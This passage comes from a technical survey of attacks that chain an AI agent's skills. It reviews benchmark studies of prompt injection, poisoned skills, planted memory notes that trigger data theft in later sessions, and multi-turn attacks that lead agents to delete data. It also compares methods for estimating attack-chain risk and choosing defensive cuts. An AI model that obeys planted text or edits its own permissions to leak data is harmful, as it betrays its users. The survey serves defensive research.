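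| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: harm done | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

Overall success therefore ranged from 12.1% to 45.8%, depending on the model and the platform. Using both scores reveals differences that the success rate alone can hide. DeepSeek-V4 did harm about equally often on both platforms. But only 47% to 71% of the chains formed on Nanobot led to harm, compared with 90% to 99% on OpenClaw.

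The team also tried three popular skill scanners on Nanobot, removing every skill that a scanner flagged. Chain formation fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%, so at least half of it remained whichever scanner was used. This supports the main claim that checking skills one at a time isn't enough. CompoSkill used only skills that had passed the platform's own audits, yet the scanners flagged some of them, so whether a skill passes depends on the scanner. Some of the drop may have come from agents having fewer skills to work with, and the team reports no run that removed the same number of skills at random.

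Average success rose from 35.2% for chains of two skills to 55.4% for three, then fell to 37.8% for four, 33.6% for five and 21.8% for six. *CompoSkill* attributes the early rise to the bridge skill, which makes a suspicious handoff look like routine paperwork, and says further steps mostly add chances to fail. Multiplying a fixed success rate per step fits these results poorly. But the figures come only from DeepSeek-V4 running on Nanobot, and the same combination scored 45.6% on three-skill chains in the main tests. If the choice of cases can move a result by about ten points, the small drop from four skills to five means little.

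CompoSkill's biggest omission is that it did not test the skills separately for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm came from combining the skills and how much came from agents obeying a planted instruction. The clean versions do not settle this because they measured how well the agents did their ordinary work.

### Skills together and apart

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* builds its tests, called SCR-Bench, around that comparison. The first test has 150 pairs of skills. One skill in each pair can only find things, such as files or devices, and the other can act on them. A run counts as a success only if the second skill changes the state of a mock system by acting on the target that the first skill found.

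Averaged over nine models, the success rate was 0% with the finding skill alone and 1.4% with the acting skill alone. With both skills and an ordinary work request, it was 33.6%. Explicit instructions to use the two skills together raised it only to 35.9%, so most of the models that formed the chain didn't need those instructions.

The low rates for single skills partly reflect the success rule, which a run can hardly meet with half the chain missing. The 33.6% rate also combines very different results across models. Runs succeeded 91.5% of the time with DeepSeek-V4 and never with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower success rate with both skills (1.3%) than with the acting skill alone (1.7%). Newer models weren't reliably safer, as the rate was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

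In a second test, the agent can install a harmful skill in both conditions, which makes the comparison cleaner. The agent either gets no advice or first uses a security-review skill that reports that the harmful skill is safe. Across five models and 401 trials each, the installation rate rose from 1.1% without advice to 83.9% with it. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model, the rate rose from 0% to 25.2%.

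The third test, on approving risky requests, gives weaker support. Approval averaged 15.7% with unrelated background text, 27.0% with relevant background and no second skill, and 34.0% with strongly worded advice from another skill. Most of the increase came from the relevant background. In a subset of 52 cases, a skill that reported plain findings raised approval only from 14.6% to 18.4%, well below the 35.1% for relevant background alone.

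Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, come closer to ordinary use by testing requests that contain no hint of the harm. They took 4,000 public skills and eight harmful outcomes, such as stealing passwords or planting a back door. For each outcome, they identified two complementary abilities it required and picked 70 pairs of skills that supplied them, 560 pairs in all. They ran each pair in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and counted only effects that actually occurred there.

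Under a harmless request, these complementary pairs produced the harmful outcome 17.0% of the time (about 95 of 560 pairs). The rate was 7.1% for pairs chosen because their descriptions resembled the harmful goal, and 3.1% for random pairs (about 17 pairs). Having the right abilities evidently mattered more than having descriptions that resembled the goal.

The researchers also rewrote the skills so that each still passed a scanner but the two worked together better. Success under the harmless request rose to 52.3% for complementary pairs but only to 4.5% for random ones. This is a different threat because the attacker must get the altered skills installed.

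Zhou and colleagues describe success under harmless requests as low, which is hard to reconcile with the 52.3% figure. Their example of a harmless request in the password theft case asks only which settings are present or missing, and gives no address to send data to. Published records of the successful runs would help explain where the data went, and why.

### When the request itself names the harm

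In the next two studies, the attacker talks to the agent directly. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document, then delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally clear out all compressed files to save space. Each request sounds sensible, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy.

To build such attacks automatically, one model plans a chain of two to six tool calls and another runs each call to check that it works. A third writes innocent-sounding requests for every step except the last. These requests go into a made-up conversation history in which the agent under test has already cooperated. The attacking model then has three turns to get the agent to carry out the final step.

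Across 483 cases and eight models, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figure doesn't cover current ones. More importantly, the agents never chose the early steps, so STAC measures whether an agent will finish a chain presented to it as one it had started.

Li and colleagues also asked for the final goal in a single turn, with no history, on 390 of the cases. This worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Part of the 22-point difference may come from the full attack having more than one attempt, while the single-turn version had only one. Preparing a chain made more difference on real file and browser tools, where the attacker knew much less about the system. It raised success on 32 matched tasks from 12.5% to 35.5%, a gain of about seven tasks.

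The strongest evidence against blaming the combination of skills comes from SkillReact, the checker that flagged 47,075 pairs. Wang and colleagues ran live trials of one pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. They used 13 flagged pairs and directly asked the agent to do both steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the run command in 36. In a stricter rerun on three of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine.

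Haiku's result looks like a dramatic confirmation of the static count. But Wang and colleagues then kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, using six models from other companies with three runs each:

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
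| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair didn't make models more likely to comply. They complied most often with no skills at all, perhaps because the skills' extra text made the request look more out of place. If the researchers had tested only the risky pair, 11 out of 18 would have looked like evidence that the pair was dangerous. The same doubt applies to Haiku's 39 out of 39, since Haiku wasn't among the six models. It also applies to CompoSkill, because its planted instructions spell out the steps and it has no run with the skills separated.

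This comparison can't show whether an agent would join two skills unprompted, because the request named the harmful act and a model didn't have to notice that one skill's output could feed another. No tools ran in this comparison either. The researchers scored only whether a model's reply went along with the request, and a model can agree to something it has no means of doing, so the test also can't show whether a combination gives an agent a new power. With only 18 runs per row, the risky pair could be some 25 points worse than the unrelated one and still produce these numbers by chance.

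The studies fit together better when the requests are set side by side:

| Study | What the agent was asked to do | Parts apart | Parts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR-Bench, finding and acting | An ordinary task | 0% to 1.4% | 33.6% |
| SCR-Bench, vouching for a skill | Consider an installation | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| *Runaway Reaction* | A harmless task | 3.1% (random pairs) | 17.0% |
| *STAC* | The final harmful step | 72.8% | 95.1% |
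| SkillReact | An openly harmful act | 61% to 94% | 61% |

When the request didn't state the harm, having the parts together raised success at least fivefold, compared with 1.3 times in STAC and no difference in SkillReact. The studies used different models and scoring, so this is only a pattern. It is plausible because when someone asks outright for harm, the outcome depends mostly on whether the model refuses. Otherwise, what the agent has available to combine matters much more.

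The contract theft belongs with the first group because neither the planted sentence, which states a new address, nor the user's request for an ordinary email sounds harmful. SkillReact's result supports running the fourth comparison in the office assistant's table and only weakly supports ignoring the combination.

### How these tests can mislead

All these success rates depend on how much effort went into making the attacks succeed. STAC's software revised or discarded chains that didn't run, and *Runaway Reaction* picked the best-matched pairs out of 4,000 skills. The rates therefore show what a well-prepared attacker might achieve against a chosen target, not how likely a user with a few random skills is to be harmed.

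Weak attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. In an earlier batch of SkillReact trials, planted instructions produced no forbidden tool calls in 27 attempts, which may reflect weak instructions more than resistant models. An adaptive attack isn't necessarily the worst case either. When Li and colleagues gave their attacking model the exact wording of the agent's defence, the attack's success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The attacking model had switched from natural-looking conversation to elaborate excuses, which the agent refused more readily.

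*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* advises reporting attacks through planted text separately from misuse by the person instructing the agent. STAC and SkillReact test this kind of misuse. A company that trusts its staff but lets its agent read the web should give more weight to planted-text attacks.

Scoring is another source of error. In STAC the same model, GPT-4.1, planned the attacks, carried them out and judged the results, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. CompoSkill also used a model as judge but reviewed the verdicts by hand. Fixed rules avoid the risk that the attack text will mislead the judge, but they can miss an attack in which the agent writes the stolen data into the body of a message or alters the attacker's address.

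Short tests can make a defence look more effective than it is. One of STAC's defences was an instruction to the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% on the attacker's first turn, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%.

### Have newer benchmarks closed the gap on later sessions?

Chu's survey, which ended in April 2026, found no security benchmark that tested for harm in a later session. Several now do.

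*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., May 2026) tested an email assistant with four kinds of memory. A single email plants an instruction that stays inactive until the user mentions a topic such as taxes or health, and the assistant then sends the user's message to the attacker. A program rewrote each attack email for up to 40 rounds to make it work. Even after 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini and up to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory.

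*AgentCanary* (2026) followed in June with attacks that spread plausible steps over several sessions. Of the attacks in its collection, only poisoned skills were harder for agents to resist. In August, *ECLIPSE* (2026) added 120 malicious tasks with long chains of tools. It tests whether an attack survives many rounds of planning, which is a different problem from surviving the end of a session.

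The October benchmark in *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often an attack is planted and how often it later does harm. Of its 101 attacks, 36 are planted in a memory file and 30 in a list of tasks that the agent starts up to carry out without a user. The success rate for planting memory attacks ranged from 8.3% on GPT-5.4 to 66.7% on Qwen3-235B. On four of the five models, 79% to 100% of the planted memory attacks did harm in at least one of five later sessions, although GPT-5.4's 100% rests on three cases. The rate was 44% on GLM-5, which often asked the user to confirm before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

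*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 288 two-session cases. In each case, the tester plants a false rule, checks that the agent has kept it, removes the source and sets an ordinary task in a new session. When agents had kept a rule from outside content, they followed it 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 55.7% of the cases where they had kept the rule, they followed it, finished the user's task and did nothing that looked odd. A test that checked only for completed work and strange behaviour would have missed these attacks.

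Benchmark results differ on whether planted notes become less effective over time. *After the Attacker Leaves* found no steady decline over five sessions. In *MemHarmBench*, four unrelated sessions between planting and use cut attack success from 70% to 60% on one model and from 62.5% to 50% on another. This may be because *After the Attacker Leaves* repeats the same follow-up request each time and leaves the memory file alone, while *MemHarmBench* lets the agent do other work, which gives it chances to overwrite the note.

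Both designs also make the attack easier than it would be in ordinary use. The repeated follow-up request always matches the topic of the planted note, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but most of a real user's requests wouldn't. In the first session, *MemHarmBench* asks the agent to adopt a working rule, and asks once more if the agent doesn't adopt it.

Baek and colleagues recommend that every test report how long it ran, what the agent kept between stages and whether the attack survived a change of session. Tests of combined skills still fall short of that standard. STAC and *Runaway Reaction* both stay within one session, so they can't catch a skill that saves something today for another skill to use next week.

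Attacks that need the agent to change its own permissions are also poorly covered. The email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench* can write to anyone from the start. In *MemHarmBench*, an attack succeeds when the attacker's choice appears in the agent's work. Neither benchmark requires an agent to lift a restriction in its own settings before it can do harm, as the office assistant must. Both benchmarks also omit the slowest threats in Chu's grid, such as triggers hidden in a model's weights.

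## Estimating how likely a chain is to succeed

Benchmark results give success rates for attacks on other people's agents. A team that wants a figure for its own agent can test the whole chain, or estimate the chance that each step succeeds and combine the estimates along the paths of an attack graph. Estimating takes less work, but the result depends heavily on how the team combines the estimates.

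### Two paths and three answers

In the office assistant's attack graph, the assistant either obeys the planted page at once or stores a false note and obeys it later. Suppose each step has the following chance of success (the numbers are invented).

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The assistant obeys the page at once | 0.3 |
| It stores the false note | 0.4 |
| It obeys the note later | 0.5 |
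| It adds the attacker's address to its settings | 0.5 |
| It reads the contract | 0.9 |
| It sends the email | 0.8 |

Both paths need the last three steps, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The path through immediate obedience scores 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, and the path through memory scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.072.

These products depend on four assumptions:

- the assistant fetches the planted page, and the user later asks it to send the contract;
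- each rate comes from runs in which all the earlier steps on the path had succeeded;
- the last three steps work equally often on both paths;
- nobody notices the attack and stops it.

The assumption about earlier steps is the easiest to get wrong. The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given that the first succeeded*. Multiplying rates measured this way is correct even if the steps are dependent, but if the team tested each step separately, multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent.

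The team can combine the two paths in at least three ways:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Take the higher path | The larger of 0.108 and 0.072 | 0.108 |
| Treat the paths as independent | 1 − (1 − 0.108) × (1 − 0.072) | 0.172 |
| Treat the last three steps as one shared event | (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) × 0.36 | 0.158 |

Using only the higher path's probability ignores the other path. Treating the paths as independent gives the attacker two chances at the last three steps, which makes sense if an assistant that fails to edit its settings today might manage it next week. The shared-event rule gives only one chance, which makes sense if the edit fails for a lasting reason, such as a locked file. The true likelihood of success is probably between these last two estimates.

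The last two rules also assume that obeying at once and obeying later are unrelated. Without that assumption, the shared-event answer could range from 0.108, if every page that works later would also have worked at once, to 0.18, if no page works both ways.

*MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing agents, reports both the easiest path and the total exposure across all paths. It uses levels such as "low" and "high" instead of probabilities. Reporting both is sensible because several paths of similar difficulty can add up to a serious risk even if none stands out.

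If the attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.158 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.158)¹⁰, or about 0.82. But attempts on the same assistant are rarely independent. Suppose half of all such assistants were immune, and each attempt on the other half had a 0.317 chance of success. The average chance for one attempt would still be about 0.158, but at least one of ten attempts would succeed against only about 49% of assistants.

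### How ATAG scores a path

ATAG, Gandhi and colleagues' attack-graph tool for applications with several agents, scores each step by multiplying the scores of everything that step needs. A known vulnerability contributes its published attack success rate, and an earlier result contributes its own score. Each attack-graph rule can also have its own score. If several steps lead to the same result, ATAG takes the highest score. It treats the final result's score as the path's risk and ranks the paths by it.

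This rule gives 0.108 when applied to the office assistant's two paths as separate lists of steps, but only about 0.03 when applied to the graph itself. The settings edit and the file read both require that the model has set out to email the contract, which scores 0.3. The edit then scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the read scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The email needs both, so the rule multiplies 0.15 × 0.27 × 0.8 and counts the 0.3 twice.

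The same thing happens in ATAG's own email application. The published rules multiply the score for the first prompt injection into the score for the final data theft four times. If that injection worked half the time, it would contribute a factor of 0.0625 instead of 0.5. A path that splits and rejoins therefore looks less likely to succeed than it is, and may rank below a path that is harder to carry out.

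ATAG also scores each agent by multiplying its success rate by the number of connections it has to other agents. The office assistant has none, so its score would be zero.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes another rule, which scores a chain by its lowest step score. It describes this score as a lower bound on the overall risk, because an attack may also succeed by other routes. But if the scores are probabilities, the lowest one is an upper bound for that chain, since a chain can't succeed more often than its hardest step. For the office assistant, this rule gives 0.3 for obeying at once and 0.4 for the path through memory. Both figures are well above 0.158 and put the two paths in the wrong order.

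### Bayesian attack graphs and shared causes

A Bayesian attack graph avoids the double counting. Each node has a table that gives its chance of being true for every combination of values of the nodes it directly depends on. Software then calculates the chance of the final harm from all the tables together, so a cause shared by several steps counts only once.

The graph can also include causes that aren't steps of the attack, such as how convincing the planted text is. Suppose half of all planted texts are convincing and half are clumsy. With a convincing text, the model sets out to send the contract 80% of the time and edits its settings 90% of the time. With a clumsy one, the figures are 8% and 10%. On average, the first step succeeds 44% of the time and the second 50%, the same as in the shared-event calculation.

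Multiplying the averages gives 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22 for the two steps together. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.364, because most texts that pass the first step are convincing and will probably pass the second. With the file read and the email included, the chance of theft is 0.262 instead of 0.158, although no step is easier on average.

Test results can also update the probabilities in a Bayesian graph. If the model follows a planted text in a test, the chance that the text is convincing rises from 50% to 91%, and the expected chance of the settings edit rises from 50% to 83%.

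*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Bayesian networks for this reason. It notes that attack trees handle shared causes poorly and that attack graphs often need strong assumptions of independence. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that large Bayesian networks are hard to compute and to fill with data. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and few teams could measure more than a handful of them. Like the causal threat graph, a Bayesian network can't contain loops.

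Analysts can simplify the estimate by assuming that each stage of an attack depends only on the stage before it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this, then multiplies the resulting rates to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The paper acknowledges that the simplified network can't be used to answer other questions, such as how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another.

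### Why multiplying published rates can mislead

If a team has no test results of its own and multiplies success rates for each step taken from the literature, its estimate for the whole chain can easily be too high or too low.

Published attack success rates often count different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A benchmark that rewrites each attack until it works may report a rate many times higher for the same weakness.

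The choice of model alone can change the estimate by a factor of 100. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks planted in emails succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying the success rates of two such steps gives an estimate between 0.04% and 4% for the chain.

A rate may also leave out a necessary step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that the usual test of prompt injection assumes the agent has already retrieved the planted text. The office assistant's 0.3 is based on the same assumption. If the assistant had a one in ten chance of fetching the attacker's page, the chance of theft would fall from 0.158 to about 0.016.

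Small samples also make estimates unreliable, especially when they produce a zero. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted text at different points in a run, with 20 trials for each. The success rate fell from 60% at the first point to 0% at the fourth and fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 38.7% to 78.1%, and the interval for each zero extends up to 16.1%. A team that entered zero for such a step would conclude that the whole path was impossible.

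When steps are linked, multiplying their success rates usually gives too low an estimate, as in the example of the convincing text. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives rates for one six-agent system. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43% of the time, and those through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 13%, but attacks that cascaded through the system succeeded 28% of the time. This comparison is only suggestive because the two categories don't exactly match the steps of the cascade.

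In the CompoSkill tests, Liu and colleagues found that chains of three skills succeeded more often than chains of two. This is the clearest evidence against fixed step rates. If the rates were fixed, adding a skill couldn't raise a chain's chance of success, because that chance is the product of the rates and no rate exceeds 1. The added skill must have changed the chance of the other steps succeeding.

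Longer chains can also fail much more often than a constant rate predicts. In *SynChain* (2026), an attack on agents that operate a computer succeeded 35.56% of the time across three linked tasks. If every link had the same chance of success, the rate across five tasks would be about 18%, but the measured rate was 1.11%. By contrast, *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that chained attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, well above the average for all attacks. Evidently, adding a step does not change the success rate by a standard amount.

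Attackers also retry and learn from their failures. *IterInject* (2026) used feedback from each failed attack to write the next one. It succeeded in 635 of 992 cases on four models, and the first success came on the third try on average. The paper credits 616 of the successes to the retries. That seems too high, because one model's average was 1.62 tries, which means at least 38% of the successes on that model came on the first try. Even so, the success rate for one attempt is a poor estimate of how often an attacker who can keep revising will succeed.

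An attacker may be able to refine an attack over many attempts on other models before trying it on the office assistant. In the public contest, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

### What an AIVSS score measures

Many companies will want a single score instead of a set of path probabilities. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) provides one. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

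AIVSS starts from a flaw's score under CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors:

- autonomy;
- power of its tools;
- reliance on natural language;
- use of context;
- unpredictability;
- opacity;
- lasting memory;
- changing identities;
- work with other agents;
- self-modification.

The formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

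uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the flaw that lets a web page plant a false note in the office assistant's memory has a CVSS score of 5. An assessor might give the assistant 1 for autonomy, natural language, unpredictability and memory, 0.5 for tools, context, opacity and self-modification, and 0 for the other two factors. The sum is 6, so the uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91. With no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 7.9, which OWASP classes as high.

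If the company locks the settings file, it blocks every path to the contract theft in the assistant's graph. In the formula, self-modification falls from 0.5 to 0, but the score falls only from 7.9 to 7.7.

No term in the formula depends on paths. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach, but that judgement enters the formula through the CVSS score. An assessor who recognised the locked file as a strong control could also apply the factor of 0.67, which would lower the score to 5.1, but only if they already knew about the path. The factor is also very blunt, since no flaw with strong controls can score above 6.7, however severe.

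OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ranks, so the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10. It therefore advises assessors not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent. But the formula adds up ten ranked ratings. It gives the same half point to an agent that can rewrite its own settings as to one with incomplete logs, though the method doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous. A team can use AIVSS scores to sort its flaws, but a score of 7.9 doesn't represent a 79% probability.

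Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a score that does depend on the path. It multiplies five ratings, including the frequency of the threat and the severity of the final harm, and divides the product by *K*, a measure of control. *K* is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. If a control cut the office assistant's chance of editing its settings from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of theft would halve and *K* would be 2. A control on a step the path doesn't use would leave *K* at 1.

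This suits attack chains better, but the scores have no unit. A warehouse robot, for example, scores 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues say such scores are only for comparison.

### Estimating what testing hasn't found

These methods cover only the chains that somebody has thought of. Statisticians can estimate what a search has missed, and the best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on it while breaking German naval codes.

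Suppose a team runs 200 tasks drawn at random from the office assistant's ordinary work, and 12 of them end in a harmful chain. One chain occurs five times, another three times, another twice, and two chains occur once each. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of chains seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

2 ÷ 200 = 1%

This is the estimated chance that the next task will produce a harmful chain the team hasn't seen. The estimate works by treating each of the 200 runs in turn as the next task and checking whether its chain appears in any of the other 199. Only two runs had a harmful chain that didn't appear in any other run.

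The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of rare and common cases. With 95% confidence, the error for *N* runs is at most 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *N*). For 200 runs, the bound is 36 percentage points, which is useless for an estimate of 1%. Reducing it to one point would take about 257,000 runs. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

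Newer methods need fewer runs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. A team can check this bound after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas an ordinary bound is valid only if the team fixes the number of runs in advance. On records of real coding agents, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. Checking only some of the results by hand reduced the human labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

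Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend the simple estimate for deciding when to release software because it is too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, while the true figure averaged 7.7%. But it met or exceeded the true figure in only 57% of samples, so a single estimate isn't a reliable upper bound.

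Capture–recapture estimates how many chains exist, rather than how likely each one is to succeed. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 12 chains in the office assistant and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's chains, so it probably found about half of all chains. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered.

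This estimate assumes that the teams work separately and that every chain is equally easy to find. If both teams find the same easy chains, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if one team specialises in memory and the other in tools, because they will find fewer chains in common. Chains that neither team knew how to look for don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

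### From fuzzing to agents

Researchers have used Good–Turing estimation in fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist in a rainforest and each kind of program behaviour to a species. The number of species seen only once indicates how many are still unseen.

The method gives an answer even when a fuzzer has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimated chance of a new behaviour is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because a new error would also be a new behaviour. A team testing the office assistant could likewise count sequences of tool calls, harmful or not. If 30 sequences occurred exactly once in 200 runs, the estimated chance of a new sequence on the next run would be 15%, which would also be the estimated upper bound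 on the chance of a new harmful sequence.

The team should count whole sequences, not single steps. Otherwise, one rare chain of five unusual tool calls could count as five rare finds. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses errors that come from counting linked parts of a program as separate discoveries.

Many fuzzers also adapt as they run, choosing new inputs that resemble earlier successes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that this raises the chance of finding a given error during the search, which breaks the assumption that every run is a draw from the same mix. The paper presents estimators that correct for the rise. Böhme's earlier tests on six programs suggest that the ordinary estimate can tolerate some of it.

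### Why attackers break the sampling assumption

An attacker is much harder to correct for than a fuzzer. The 1% estimate for the office assistant means about one ordinary task in 100 will produce a new harmful chain. An attacker who finds such a chain can trigger it on purpose every time, so its rarity in ordinary work does not protect against attacks.

Li and colleagues allow the tests to differ from real use, but only if the team knows how much more common each task will be in real use and can put a limit on the difference. Nobody knows this about an attacker's choices. They also call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because past tests would then provide no information about the next one. Their bound also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so a leaked contract counts the same as a misspelled name.

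A second search by a different method is a useful check. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to a different subject, treats rediscovery by an unrelated searcher as evidence that little is missing, even if the first searcher changed its methods along the way. Two red teams that use different methods and keep finding the same chains have probably found most of what such teams can find, though a third team with a new idea could still find more.

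These estimates therefore work best for accidents, such as the typo in the supplier's address, and for attackers who send the same text to everyone.

| Question | Method | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which known path is the most likely to succeed? | Multiply along each path and compare | A success rate for each step, from runs in which the earlier steps succeeded |
| How likely is the harm by any known path? | Bayesian attack graph | The same rates, plus how they change with shared causes |
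| How likely is success over many attempts? | Repeated tests in which the attacker can revise the attack | Full runs on the actual agent, with a stated limit on attempts |
| Which flaws should a team look at first? | AIVSS | A CVSS score, ten ratings of the agent, and the state of attacks and controls |
| How likely is ordinary use to reveal a new harmful chain? | Good–Turing | Many independent runs drawn from ordinary use, sorted by chain |
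| How many chains have the testers missed? | Capture–recapture | Lists from two teams that worked separately |
| How likely is a determined attacker to find a new chain? | None of these | No sample of ordinary runs is enough |

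## Choosing what to block and when to redo the estimate

A security team can compare controls by removing the step each one blocks from the attack graph and recalculating the office assistant's estimated chance of contract theft, which is 0.158 with no steps removed. A cut is a set of steps whose removal breaks every path to a harm. The settings edit is a cut on its own because both paths to the theft go through it. Removing only the step where the assistant immediately obeys a web page would leave the path through memory open.

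| Control, if it works perfectly | Chance of theft by the modelled paths | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | Nothing |
| Save no facts from web pages | 0.108 | Useful notes from the web |
| Never obey a web page at once | 0.072 | Help with tasks where a page gives the steps |
| Both of the above | 0 | Both of the above |
| Make the settings file read-only | 0 | The assistant can't add new contacts |
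| Remove email | 0 | All email |

An imperfect control on a shared step can reduce risk more than a perfect one elsewhere. If asking the user to confirm each new address stopped half of the settings edits, the chance of theft would fall to 0.079, lower than with a perfect block on saving facts.

Ranking the steps one at a time would hide this. A ranking by success rate would put reading the contract first (0.9), although that is part of the assistant's job, and the settings edit would only tie for third. An AIVSS score for the false note is no more useful, because locking the settings file lowered it only from 7.9 to 7.7.

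### Choosing between cuts

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) models defence as a game on an attack graph and proves that the defender does best by guarding a cut with as few points as possible. In the office assistant's graph, fetching pages, editing settings, reading files and sending email tie for the best choice. The team has to break the tie by comparing how much each block would inconvenience the user, and blocking settings edits would probably do so least.

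Finding the least burdensome cut is hard when there are many chains and controls. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and that a designer may be unable to list all the dangerous chains. It therefore gives each kind of stored text a fixed place to cut. For powerful configuration files, the least burdensome place is when the file is written. For memory, it is when a saved item would start loading automatically. An agent that has to read outside text may do so but then loses its high-risk abilities.

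Cuts also help in judging the controls a company already has. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a hidden instruction to delete files and backups across a company. The instruction could arrive inside a model or skill, enter an agent's memory later, or spread from one agent to another. Scanning new packages blocks only the first route. All three routes need an agent with the authority to delete things, so an outside check on deletions covers them all. Matsuoka still recommends blocking the routes.

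A cut can also keep an attack already under way from spreading. *Airlock* (2026) computes the minimum cut through a graph of the work that a group of agents has in progress. The graph leaves out completed steps, so it stays small however long the agents have been running.

### Rules for chains that nobody has listed

A cut breaks only the paths in the graph. If a team can't list all the paths, it can restrict what may happen at the end of any path. For example, the rule "the contract goes only to addresses that the user typed in" covers every sequence of steps that ends in an email, including those nobody has thought of.

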